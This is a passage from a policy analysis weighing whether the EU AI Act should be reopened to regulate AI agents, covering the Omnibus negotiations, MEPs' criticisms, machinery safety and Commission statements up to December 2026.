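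These are mainly features of the rules for the most capable models, so they do little to show that the Act suits an agent that another firm builds on such a model. Staffing was not fully in place either. The Commission had told the European Parliament and Council that the tasks in its Omnibus proposal would require 53 full-time posts, only 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

Some MEPs think the rules fall short even for the leading models. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* covers a debate about Anthropic's model Mythos. But amending the Act's rules on intended purpose or modification would not help with several of their complaints. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to defend itself and wanted to apply the Cyber Resilience Act sooner. José Cepeda, a Spanish Socialist,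 objected that the AI Act leaves out military systems.

The final argument against reopening the Act is that negotiators might weaken existing protections. The European Parliamentary Research Service warned during the Omnibus negotiations that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original deal. Machinery is the main example. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, leaving no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that workers' safeguards will remain uncertain until the Commission writes AI requirements into machinery law, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

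They are right about standards, but the limbo is less unusual than it sounds, because the high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products start no earlier. The main risk for the forklift driver is that the Commission's new requirements will be weaker than the Act's or arrive late.

The negotiators also strengthened parts of the Commission's proposal. They kept a registration duty that the Commission had proposed to abolish and added two bans that it had not proposed. In its March position, the European Parliament also wanted to keep providers' duty to improve their staff's knowledge of AI, which the Commission had proposed to drop. So part of the danger of weakening the Act came from the Commission's proposal, and a reopening that began with a proposal for stricter rules would at least start from a better position.

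Supporters of stricter rules also cannot protect the Act's text by staying quiet, because the Commission can propose further cuts whether or not they ask for changes.

### Statements since October 2026

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have proposed another amendment to the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report from late September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more strictly. They were weighing the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of acting if other countries did not follow.

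Since then, most of the Commission's statements have concerned enforcement and international agreements. In November, Uuk reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections, and that Virkkunen was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A pact might help with models that companies test outside Europe, which would be hard to cover by amending the AI Act.

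In Parliament, even critics of the Commission have mostly asked for enforcement or liability provisions rather than a new text. Axel Voss, the German conservative MEP, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and complained that the Commission had neglected liability. The two MEPs who joined November's open letter asked for full enforcement of the existing rules. Uuk says other members have proposed liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act. Brando Benifei comes closer to asking for new rules. He told Soares in September that Europe needs clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", but he also believes the legal powers already exist.

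National governments seem no keener to reopen the Act for agents. At the AI Board meeting on 18 November, their representatives compared experiences with staff training, sandboxes, market surveillance and the prohibitions. Uuk's account of the meeting includes no proposal to amend the Act.

The most likely route to another reopening is Virkkunen's planned further "deep cleaning" of digital laws. The European Commission's announcement of 4 November does not single out the AI Act for further changes. If the Commission includes the Act, Parliament and the Council could try to add duties for agents, as they added the nudifier ban to the Omnibus.
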